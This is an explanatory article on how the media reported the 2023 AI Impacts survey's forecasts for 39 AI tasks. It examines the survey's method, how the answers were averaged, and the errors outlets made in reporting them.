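# How the media summarised the 2023 AI Impacts survey's task forecasts

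## What the survey asked about 39 tasks, and who answered

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2,778 researchers estimated when artificial intelligence would reach various abilities and what its effects might be. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in October 2023. One part covered 39 specific tasks, and outlets including VentureBeat and TIME reported on it. Journalists usually summarised the result as AI researchers thinking that most of the 39 tasks, including producing a fake new Taylor Swift song, were at least 50% likely to be feasible within a decade. This summary can mislead because "feasible" had a technical meaning in the questionnaire and no task went to all 2,778 researchers.

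The 2023 survey was the third in a series, and AI Impacts has since run a 2024 edition. The earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Almost all the questions stayed the same from one round to the next, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). News stories used the January 2024 preprint of the 2023 results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

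### Who received the questions

To choose whom to survey, the team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The list had about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

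In a pilot, the team offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The estimated median time to complete the whole survey was 16 minutes.

Each respondent judged only four of the 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues report around 250 answers per task, after discarding those that were incomplete or had a task becoming less likely over time. The forecast for an AI bestseller therefore uses answers from roughly one in eleven of the 2,778 respondents. Since the team assigned questions at random, those 250 people should resemble the full group, but the margin of error on their average is about three times as wide as it would be with all 2,778. For each task, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, which the team combined into one average forecast.

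### What "feasible" means

The team told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs in the field "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so.

Under this test, a task can be feasible even if nobody has built a system that does it. A lab might decide against a laundry-folding robot because it sees no market, or against a fake Taylor Swift song because it expects a lawsuit, and both tasks would still count. Price hardly matters either, since the test concerns the richest labs. If a task becomes feasible in 2028, a lab that starts at once may finish in 2029, and if no lab starts, the system will never be built. So the forecasts give no date for when anyone will sell or use such a system, and the absence of a product does not refute a forecast.

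### The wording of the tasks

The charts in both versions of the paper use short labels for tasks, such as "NYT best-selling fiction". Respondents read fuller descriptions, and for the best-known tasks the added details change the meaning.

- The Taylor Swift task is to produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new song by a particular artist. Swift is only the example. The song need not be good or popular, so long as it passes for the artist's own.
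- A separate task is to compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 and to output it as a complete audio file. Here the song need not resemble anyone's work.
- The fiction task is to write a short story or a novel that is "good enough" for the New York Times bestseller list. The text does not have to reach the list, or even a publisher.
- The fine-tuning task concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Given one sentence of instruction, the AI must download an open-source model and fine-tune it without more human input, so that its score rises on a predetermined benchmark. The description sets no minimum for the rise.
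- The payment task starts from a set of specifications. The AI must build a website from scratch that can process payments, including the pages customers see, the software behind them and the secure payment connection, again without more human input.

A benchmark score shows whether an AI has succeeded at the fine-tuning task, but no comparable measure shows whether a story is "good enough" for a bestseller list, because sales also depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing.

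The rest of the list is a mixture, partly because 32 of the tasks came from the earlier surveys and the team kept every task from 2016, whether or not it thought AI could already do it. One of them is to write readable Python code for a simple sorting algorithm, which chatbots were arguably doing by the time of the survey. So the claim about "most of 39 tasks" partly concerns abilities that AI already had or was close to having.

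Several of the game tasks are harder than their labels suggest. AI had beaten the best Go players years before 2023, but the task is to beat them after training on only as many games as they have played. According to the task description, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the Go champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. Another task is to beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time, using only video of the screen. Respondents also made forecasts for poker, Angry Birds and Atari games.

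The robotics tasks include folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, and running 5 kilometres through city streets on two legs faster than the fastest humans. The translation tasks range from matching a fluent bilingual person untrained in translation to translating a newly discovered language into English using a single document written in both languages. The mathematics tasks range from matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, where the problems have known answers, to solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

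That last task was one of seven the team added in 2023. The fine-tuning and payment tasks were also new, as were wiring a house, patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source project, replicating a machine learning study, and carrying out such a study and writing it up. All seven descriptions rule out further human input once the AI has its instructions, while most of the older ones don't specify whether it is allowed.

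### Two questions about all human work

Two other questions covered human work as a whole. They were separate from the 39 tasks, and the team did not calculate the answers to them from the task forecasts.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", where "task" means anything that workers do. The average forecast, from 1,714 answers, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast for FAOL, from 774 answers, gave it a 50% chance by 2116. Both definitions, like the test for the 39 tasks, concern feasibility and not adoption, but only HLMI and FAOL also require machines to be cheaper than people.

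The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The team does not know the cause. One possibility is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also guess that some people pictured only physical work when they read "occupations", and that some took full automation to mean actual adoption, despite the question's wording. Answers to two such similar questions differ by decades, which is a reason to read the descriptions of the 39 tasks closely too.

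### Objections to the questions and the sample

Three AI researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, mostly for its questions about human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He thought the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when.

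Neither complaint applies easily to the 39 tasks. Respondents did not have to assume that AI would ever do them, because they could answer "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. The tasks also have written descriptions, some quite exact. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing careful risk analysis, and noted that nobody asked them to back up their predictions. That point does apply to the task forecasts, which are also quick judgments given without reasons.

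Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample. The six venues do not include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and she suspected that more junior people, who have less email to answer, would be more likely to respond.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. Grace replied that she had written about the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that beliefs within AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think". She also defended asking about extinction, saying it matters whether most AI researchers consider it a real concern.

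A reader of Grace's EA Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised a more general worry about the sample, that researchers who are not concerned about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The team had tried to prevent this with a vague invitation, payments and reminders, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists among the survey's strengths. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, but the emails also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more. Dietterich's refusal is a clear case of someone dropping out because of the content. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, for unknown reasons.

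In the journal version, Grace and colleagues note that the 15% response rate is within the usual range for a large expert survey, and they report finding no bias that would greatly affect the results. Their main check used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The abstract's summary, that "most groups responded at similar rates", understates these differences. The lower response rate among highly cited people also lends some support to Mitchell's suspicion about junior people, but the effect on the forecasts may be small, since citation counts made no significant difference to when respondents expected HLMI.

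A second check is weaker than it first appears because it counts only people who chose the top answer. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the timing of HLMI, and 10.3% to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The team takes this as evidence that few of them had an ideological stake in the subject. Including those who answered "a lot" raises the count for social impacts to 1,113 people, about 40% of all respondents.

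The evidence closest to the 39 tasks is a comparison between venues. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, so the team checked whether authors from the four added venues held different views. For 30 of the 32 older tasks, the two groups' 50% years differed by less than seven months. The difference was under a month for the Taylor Swift song and under five months for the bestseller. The comparison excludes authors at FAccT and AIES unless they had also published at one of the six venues.

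## How the answers became dates and a count of tasks

To get a date such as 2028 for the fake Taylor Swift song, the team turned the three answers from each respondent who had judged that task into a curve, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

### From three answers to a curve

The questionnaire had two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team randomly assigned half the respondents to each framing, and each person kept it throughout.

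The team first had to clean some of the answers. A few people had typed a calendar year such as 2033 where the question asked for a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. Others had given three probabilities that added up to 100%, as if dividing 100 points among the dates. The team dropped those answers if the same person had elsewhere given probabilities that fell over time. Exclusions of all kinds removed at most 1,356 of the 17,793 answers about tasks, occupations, HLMI and FAOL, or under 8%.

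The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three answers. This is a standard way to describe a waiting time, such as the wait for the third phone call of the day when calls come at random. The cumulative probability starts at 0% and climbs towards 100%. One parameter sets whether the chance is highest at the start or builds up first, and the other stretches the curve over a shorter or longer period. In the simplest gamma distribution, the exponential, something that has not happened yet has the same chance of happening in the next year, however long the wait has already been. If the cumulative probability reaches 50% after m years, then after t years it is 1 − 2^(−t/m).

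A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found some poor fits. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied a 99.98% chance. In the worst cases, the curve missed the respondent's 10% or 90% point, but never the 50% one. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that match all three points, and the aggregate results hardly changed, so the choice of gamma distribution matters less than the next step.

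### A worked example of the averaging

The team took the mean of all the individual curves' probabilities for each future year. The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast, and the task's 50% year is the year in which that curve reaches 50%.

Suppose only three people judge a task, and an exponential curve fits each person's answers. Ana's curve reaches 50% after 2 years, Ben's after 10 and Carla's after 40. The aggregate forecast is the average of the three curves, 1 − 2^(−t/2), 1 − 2^(−t/10) and 1 − 2^(−t/40), and it reaches 50% after about 8.1 years.

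| | After 2 years | After 8.1 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| Ben | 13% | 43% | 94% |
| Carla | 3% | 13% | 50% |
| Mean (aggregate forecast) | 22% | 50% | 81% |
| Median (middle value) | 13% | 43% | 94% |

Ben and Carla think the task will probably still be out of reach after 8.1 years, but Ana's confidence pulls the mean up to 50%. So "50% by year X" does not mean that most experts expect the task by year X.

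The opposite can happen too. If Ana gave a task even odds by year 8, Ben gave it even odds by year 10, and Carla answered "never", two of the three would give the task at least even odds by year 10, but the aggregate forecast for that year would be 36%.

The team had good reason to average probabilities instead of years, because this limits the effect of extreme answers. Some respondents gave enormous numbers, and each "never" counted as 100 million years. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI is 50 years, but the mean is about 457,000. With averaged probabilities, if Carla in the original example changed her answer from 40 years to "never", the 50% year would move only from 8.1 to 10.7 years away.

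### Other ways of averaging

Adamczewski also tried the median, which takes the middle respondent's probability for each year. In the example, that respondent is always Ben, so the 50% year would be 10 years away instead of 8.1. In the table, as Adamczewski found in the real data, the median is below the mean in the early years and above it later, because a few confident people raise the mean at first and a few doubtful ones hold it down afterwards.

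That comparison covers HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations, but not the 39 tasks. Switching to the median could make a task's 50% year earlier or later, depending on whether the two curves cross before or after they reach 50%. The answers and Adamczewski's code are public, so anyone could work out the task dates this way.

Adamczewski prefers the median partly for convenience, and rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme predictions. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, it yields about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, it yields 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But the method doesn't work well on this survey, because for nearly every year some of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such curve can pull the result close to that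 extreme.

Adamczewski more firmly recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single 50% year, and showing how far respondents disagreed. When he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. A single year hides such disagreement, both here and for the 39 tasks.

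### The effect of the two framings

The two framings produce very different forecasts, although in principle they should agree. Someone who expects even odds in 20 years should also put the chance within 20 years at 50%. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast reached 50% after 17 years under the fixed-probabilities framing and after 34 years under the fixed-years framing. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, comes from combining the two groups' answers.

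The two question formats produced different answers even before anyone fitted curves to them. Among people asked for a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, according to Adamczewski. Among people asked for a probability, the median for 20 years was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. The forecasts for retail salespeople show the same gap. The median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for a number of years expected a 50% chance by that year or sooner.

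Grace and colleagues report the size of the gap for HLMI but not for individual tasks. They call the effect systematic, and it ran in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. They also count it as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, because a seemingly unimportant change in wording should not change the answers so much. Nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts. The published dates are a compromise between the two framings, and all of them would probably have been later if the team had used only the fixed-years framing.

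The framings matter in another way for the earliest tasks. The fixed-years group, half of the respondents, gave no probabilities for dates before 2033, so their part of the aggregate forecast for 2028 comes from the shape of the gamma curve between the survey date and 2033. The claim about what is likely "within ten years" has firmer support, because ten years was one of the periods they had to judge.

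### The dates for the best-known tasks

In its post announcing the preprint, AI Impacts put the song, the payment site and the fine-tuning of a language model within five years, which means by 2028. It put the bestseller at about 2030.

The main chart of task forecasts marks each 50% year with a circle and draws a line through it, from the year the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, the circle would be at 8.1 years and the line would run from about 2.4 to about 28 years. The line combines each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people, so it would stay about as long if ten times as many researchers had answered. Readers can easily mistake it for a margin of error, which would show how precisely the survey had measured the average opinion and would shrink with more respondents.

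Grace and colleagues plot these ranges without printing the years at either end, so the exact figures for the four tasks have to come from the public data. The chart in the journal version appears to list the tasks from the earliest 50% year to the latest. Writing simple Python code comes first and the high school history essay second. The song is 11th of the 39 tasks, the payment site 14th, fine-tuning 18th and the bestseller 26th. If fine-tuning reaches 50% by 2028, the 17 tasks ahead of it do too, so the forecasts gave nearly half the list at least even odds within five years.

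The preprint's abstract lists the song among the tasks with at least a 50% chance of being achieved by 2028. The journal version's abstract omits the song but keeps the payment site and fine-tuning. The song's forecast does not seem to have moved later, since the chart still places it earlier than both.

### Thirty-three tasks, not 35

In the preprint, the team wrote that all but four of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. That would make 35 tasks. The preprint then listed six that would take longer:

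| Task | Years until a 50% chance | 50% year | New in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 | 2035 | No |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 | 2035 | Yes |
| Install the wiring in a house | 17 | 2040 | Yes |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 19 | 2042 | Yes |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 | No |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 27 | 2050 | Yes |

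The "four" is a mistake, since the list correctly names six tasks. Grace and colleagues changed the sentence to "all but six" in the journal version, which leaves 33 tasks. Their chart also has 33 tasks in the panel for earlier dates and these six in the panel for later ones. They may have counted only the four tasks that were well past the ten-year mark, since the other two are just two years past it. Several news outlets used the wrong number.

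The correction is small, since 33 of 39 tasks is 85% and 35 would have been 90%, and "most" is accurate either way. The count depends a lot on the choice of tasks. Of the 32 tasks from earlier surveys, 30 were given at least a 50% chance within ten years. Of the seven that the team added in 2023, only three were: the payment site, fine-tuning and patching a security flaw. A list with more tasks like the new ones would have produced a less striking headline.

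The count also depends on the cutoff and the method. With a cutoff of 12 years instead of ten, it would be 35. Using only the fixed-years answers would probably have given fewer than 33, because that framing produces later dates.

### Changes since the earlier surveys

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both, and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier. Because the second survey also took place about fourteen months after the first, the average wait until the 50% year fell by roughly two years.

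The changes for individual tasks also varied widely around the average. Among the well-known tasks, the bestseller forecast moved furthest. AI Impacts described it as having "dropped by more than half", to about 2030. Grace and colleagues tested the changes among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing, using a method that trims the most extreme answers. The typical answer for the bestseller fell by about six years, the largest drop for any of the 32 tasks. The typical answer for the song fell by 2.4 years, but that change was not statistically significant. Only seven of the 32 changes were significant, all towards earlier dates. Chance alone would produce about one or two significant results in that many tests, so there was probably a real shift, but the survey cannot establish one for most individual tasks.

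Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, however, and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. They describe these as the tasks asked about in 2016, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts 32 milestones in that survey, so the comparison seems to cover just over half of them.

Both results can be true if forecasts slipped between 2016 and 2022 and then recovered only part of the way. A later date also doesn't necessarily mean that a task looked harder. If researchers thought a task was ten years off in 2016 and five years off in 2023, its expected date moved from 2026 to 2028 even though the wait halved. Even so, dates slipped for most tasks (15 of 18), and a reader who saw only the comparison with 2022 would think the dates had been getting steadily earlier. The HLMI forecast did get earlier in each round, from 2061 to 2060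 and then to 2047.

The bestseller forecast is an exception to the slippage. It moved earlier, to about 2030 in the 2023 survey. Published accounts disagree about whether the 2016 forecast was 2049 or 2059, so the shift was roughly two or three decades.

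## How news outlets reported the task forecasts

A full report of a task forecast has to include the date, the probability and the fact that the survey asked about feasibility. Most outlets gave the date but left out at least one of the other two. The survey team had already left out some of these details in its own summaries.

### The team's own summaries

In the preprint's abstract, Grace and colleagues wrote of a 50% chance of AI systems "achieving several milestones by 2028". This overstates the survey's findings, because a task can be feasible in 2028 without anyone having done it. The abstract also describes the song as "indistinguishable from a new song by a popular musician" but omits that the original question made experienced listeners the judges. This leaves the standard unclear, since a fake might fool a casual radio listener but not a fan, or fool fans but be detected by technical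 analysis of the recording.

In its blog post announcing the preprint, AI Impacts kept the word "feasible" but left out the 50% probability. It said that systems that can do the three best-known tasks "are forecast to be feasible" within five years. The post also loosened the description of the song task, asking only for a song that "sounds like it's by e.g. Taylor Swift".

The abstract of the journal version is more carefully worded than the preprint's. Grace and colleagues gave the milestones "at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028" and put the survey's date, October 2023, in the first sentence. But they cut the song milestone and the words "autonomously" and "from scratch". Omitting "autonomously" matters for the fine-tuning task, because engineers were already fine-tuning language models in 2023 and the survey asked when an AI could do it alone from one sentence of instruction.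 The new abstract came 21 months after the preprint, too late for most of the coverage.

### Extinction first, tasks second

News stories rarely focused on the task forecasts. Scientific American described the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on one theme, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Examples include Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* and BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction*. Two stories dated 4 January also emphasised the risk to humanity: the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) and, on the science site IFLScience, Felton's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy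 Humanity* (2024).

Some coverage also misreported the headline 5% figure, which was the median answer to a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Felton called it the mean, which was about 16%. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. In the preprint, 48% is the share among people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and the share among all participants is 57.8%.

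News outlets usually gave the tasks a sentence or a short paragraph. Semafor mentioned only one task, in half a sentence. Gizmodo used the tasks of writing a hit song and a bestseller to set up a joke about AI overlords who entertain people before killing them.

Other outlets gave the tasks more space or described them more carefully. The technology site VentureBeat listed ten of them, and IT Brew, which covers the IT industry, mentioned two of them right after the extinction figure. TIME published Pillay's short profile *Katja Grace* in September 2024. When the journal version came out in October 2025, the payments-industry site PYMNTS covered it in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

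| Source | Wording | Probability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | "write an NYT bestseller before 2030" | Missing | Missing |
| Semafor | "music indistinguishable from that created by humans" | "Likely" | Missing |
| Felton | "the year that AI would write a bestseller" | Missing | Missing |
| Washington Examiner | "completing the vast majority of sample tasks" | 50% or greater | Missing |
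| BroBible | "achieving several milestones by 2028" | At least 50% | Missing |
| Pillay | "better than even odds of happening" | Better than even | Missing |
| IT Brew | "About 4 years until there's a 50% chance" | 50% | Missing |
| PYMNTS | "leading AI labs could produce systems" | Missing | Kept in part |
| VentureBeat | "at least a 50% chance of being feasible" | At least 50% | Defined |

Five of the nine outlets gave the right probability. Of these, only VentureBeat also gave the feasibility test, but its quoted definition of "feasible" stops just before the words "if they chose to".

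IT Brew gave the 50% probability while covering two tasks in two questions, each with a short answer in brackets, so lack of space doesn't explain why other coverage left the probabilities out. It reported a 50% chance that AI could write a story "good enough to make it" to the bestseller list within about seven years, and produce a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's within about four. IT Brew left out the survey's mention of experienced listeners, but its wording is otherwise close to the survey's, and both answers fit the published forecasts.

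### Forecasts without a probability

Gizmodo was about right on the date when AI could write a bestseller, since the survey's aggregate forecast reaches 50% around 2030. But it told readers that researchers expect AI to be able to write one by then. The forecast leaves about a 50% chance that AI still won't be able to, so a reader who finds no AI capable of it in 2030 would wrongly conclude that the survey had failed.

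Felton wrote of "the average prediction for the year", which suggests that each researcher named a year and the team averaged those years. The team averaged probabilities instead, which can give a very different date. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the imaginary forecasters in the worked example above, the 50% dates average about 17 years away, but the aggregate forecast reaches 50% after 8.1 years.

Semafor reported that researchers thought it likely that AI would reach milestones "earlier than first believed", and gave music that could pass for human work as an example. This combines two separate findings, the survey's odds for each task and the team's comparison of the forecast dates with those from 2022. The song task is also a weak example of a shift, because the change in its forecast was not statistically significant. The survey's task was harder than the one Semafor described, since the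 song had to pass for a particular artist's work.

### The count of slower tasks

VentureBeat repeated the preprint's mistaken count of "all but four" tasks, although the preprint lists six exceptions in its next paragraph. VentureBeat's list of tasks expected to take longer has only four entries.

The two missing tasks are replicating a machine learning paper and researching and writing a new one. The writer may have cut the list to fit the count, or may have misread the preprint's sentence, which combines both tasks in one awkward phrase. Either way, the list seems to confirm the wrong number. It also omits the two slower tasks that involve AI doing AI research, which some readers would have considered the most important of the six.

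### House wiring and "all 39 tasks"

The Washington Examiner made the most serious errors about the tasks, all in one paragraph. It gave house wiring as an example of a task that AI would have at least a 50% chance of doing within a decade. The preprint lists wiring as one of the exceptions, with a figure of 17 years.

In the same sentence, the payment website became "a payment processor", which is the service that moves the money for such a website. Building a processor from scratch would be a much larger job.

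The Examiner described the 39 tasks as a way to determine whether "the tested AI" was more intelligent than the average human. But the survey collected researchers' guesses about future systems. It did not test any AI, and the list of tasks was not an intelligence test.

The Examiner reported a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans "on all 39 tasks by 2047". That is the survey's date for HLMI, which covers everything human workers do. It can't be right for the 39 tasks, because AI can't be more likely to do all of them by 2047 than to do any one of them, and the aggregate forecast for solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem reaches 50% only in 2050. The same argument is a problem for the survey's own HLMI date, since HLMI should include solving such problems too.

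The Examiner's phrase about a 50% chance of completing "the vast majority" of the tasks is also ambiguous. In the survey, 33 tasks each had at least a 50% chance, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean a 50% chance that AI will do nearly all of them, which is a much bolder forecast. If each of the 33 had exactly a 50% chance, the expected number completed would be 16.5. Many had higher odds, but the survey included no question about how likely AI was to complete them all.

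The Examiner may have taken some of this from another source. It credits its quotation from Grace to New Scientist and quotes nothing from the preprint. The preprint mentions the song, the payment site and the wiring close together, but it gives the first two as examples of tasks forecast within ten years and lists the wiring as an exception. The Examiner's story alone does not show whether its writer moved the wiring into the first group or repeated someone else's mistake.

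### What reporters copied from the paper

The wording of the other stories shows which parts of the paper their writers used. BroBible pasted in the abstract's sentence about the tasks, so its story kept the 50% and the word "achieving" and, like the abstract, left out the experienced listeners. Pillay's phrase "better than even odds of happening within the next ten years" matches the caption of the preprint's main chart, but Pillay left out the "wide range of plausible dates" that follows in the caption.

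Several writers also took task names from the charts. The survey asked about a "newly discovered language", but VentureBeat and Gizmodo used "newfound", the word in the chart label. VentureBeat's list also includes "Writing simple Python code specifics and examples". The chart label is "Simple Python code given spec and examples", and the writer seems to have read "spec", short for specification, as "specifics".

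The labels probably explain some of the stranger errors too:

- Gizmodo reported that AI would be able to "build video games" before 2033. None of the 39 tasks involves building a game. The survey asked about playing games and explaining the moves, but one label is just "Random new computer game (novice level)", with no verb. It would be easy to supply the wrong one, especially with LEGO assembly on the same chart.
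- Felton had AI "competing in human marathons". The task is a 5-kilometre race through city streets, about an eighth of a marathon, and the robot has to beat the fastest humans, not just compete.
- Pillay had AI beating "pro-gamers" at all Atari games. The comparison in the survey is with professional game testers, who are paid to find faults in games and need not be top players.

The full descriptions are in an appendix near the end of the preprint, and of these nine outlets only IT Brew shows clear signs of having used them.

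### Wrong dates

Some errors have no obvious source in the labels. Felton wrote that the 2022 survey put an AI bestseller after 2050. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 dates for the bestseller in a panel with year labels from 2025 to 2035, so a date after 2050 would be far off the edge. Much later dates appear in a separate panel. Felton may have read the year from that panel, or confused the 2022 survey with the 2016 one, which forecast a date around the middle of the century. Felton got the direction of the change right but greatly exaggerated its size.

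Pillay made a similar mistake about machines outperforming humans. The year by which this had a 10% chance of happening was 2029 in the previous survey and 2027 in the latest, a change of two years, but Pillay called the new date "a decade earlier". The year for a 50% chance moved by 13 years, and Pillay may have mixed up the two.

Gizmodo also dated the survey to December 2023, although it had closed on 24 October. An error of two months makes little difference to a forecast for 2030, but later stories got the date wrong by much more.

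### The 2018 headline

Articles were already presenting probabilities as predictions before the 2023 survey. In 2018 the World Economic Forum published an article on the 2016 results titled *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict*. In the survey, 2049 was the year by which the task had a 50% chance. By the 2023 survey, about five years after the article, that year had moved to about 2030.

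The World Economic Forum's 2024 article gives a year for each of six creative or game-playing tasks, from poker in 2020 to the bestseller, but no probability for any of them. It says AI will write a book that "will make it" to the bestseller list, whereas the survey asked about one good enough to make it. The article was more careful than most outlets that year about the song task, mentioning that the song would have to deceive experienced listeners.

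The article also mixed up the two questions about all human work. It described the full automation of labor but then gave the HLMI forecast, a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans "in all tasks in 45 years". The forecast date for full automation was more than 70 years later.

The survey's organisers had simplified the 2016 results too. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* opens by stating that most machine learning researchers expect machines to create "top quality music by 2036". The date probably comes from one of the tables below, which gives a 50% chance of a Top 40 song within 20 years. But a 50% chance is not an expectation, and reaching the Top 40 measures popularity more than quality. In a table of the 2016 tasks, Asterisk likewise changed the bestseller task to writing a novel that "becomes" a bestseller.

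### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The journal version corrected the count to "all but six", but outlets have had little chance to repeat the correction. PYMNTS gave no count. Its summary of the tasks seems to draw on the journal version's main text, since both use the phrase "hit artists", which is not in the survey question. PYMNTS was one of the few outlets to convey that the forecasts were about feasibility, writing that labs "could produce" the systems, but it left out the 50% probability.

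The PYMNTS article also presents old forecasts as new. It reported that researchers had released the survey "this month" and did not mention that the answers dated from October 2023. A reader in October 2025 who saw that AI might fake a hit artist's song "within the decade" could reasonably have taken that to mean by 2035. The survey's ten-year period ended in 2033, and its forecast gave AI a 50% chance of faking such a song by 2028 at the latest. PYMNTS also took the late date for full automation as a sign of the lag between "technical feasibility and societal transformation", although the survey question behind that date was about feasibility.

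A blog post from the same month, by Vijai Robotics Tech Pulse (2025), shares a subheading with the PYMNTS story and looks like a rewrite of it. PYMNTS reported a 50% probability that machines better than humans at all tasks would be "feasible by 2047". The blog dropped the word "feasible", which the journal abstract had restored, and described the machines as existing by then.

By 2026, AI had advanced so far that Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, could cite the forecast for solving a famous open mathematics problem as an example of researchers being too cautious. The figure comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, not the 2023 one, so neither version of the count appears. Todd reports a median estimate that AI "wouldn't" solve such a problem until about 2054. If 2054 is the year by which AI has a 50% chance of success, like the dates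 from 2023, Todd turned even odds into a prediction that AI would fail until then. The 2018 headline made the reverse mistake, turning even odds by 2049 into a prediction that AI would succeed by that year.

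## Which of the tasks AI can do in 2026

AI has moved far ahead of the 2023 forecasts in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the kind of problem for which the aggregate forecast reaches 50% only in 2050. AI agents can also fine-tune language models by themselves. The evidence on the song and the bestseller is less direct, and progress on physical work has been slower.

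| Task | 50% year | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Done |
| Build a payment site | By 2028 | Very probably feasible |
| Fake a song by a particular artist | By 2028 | Probably feasible, but only looser tests |
| Write bestseller-quality fiction | About 2030 | Unsettled |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | By 2033 | Folding shown, required speed not |
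| Replicate a machine learning paper | 2035 | Partial success in 2025 |
| Work out a virtual world's equations | 2035 | Unsettled |
| Wire a house | 2040 | No known demonstration |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 2042 | Done at workshop level |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proofs of that rank, of statements people chose |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Done, with a person guiding the AI |

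### How to check a forecast

Outsiders can confirm that a task is feasible for AI once AI has done it, but they can rarely show that a task is infeasible. AI may be able to do tasks it hasn't yet done, so any count of finished tasks is a minimum for the number it can do.

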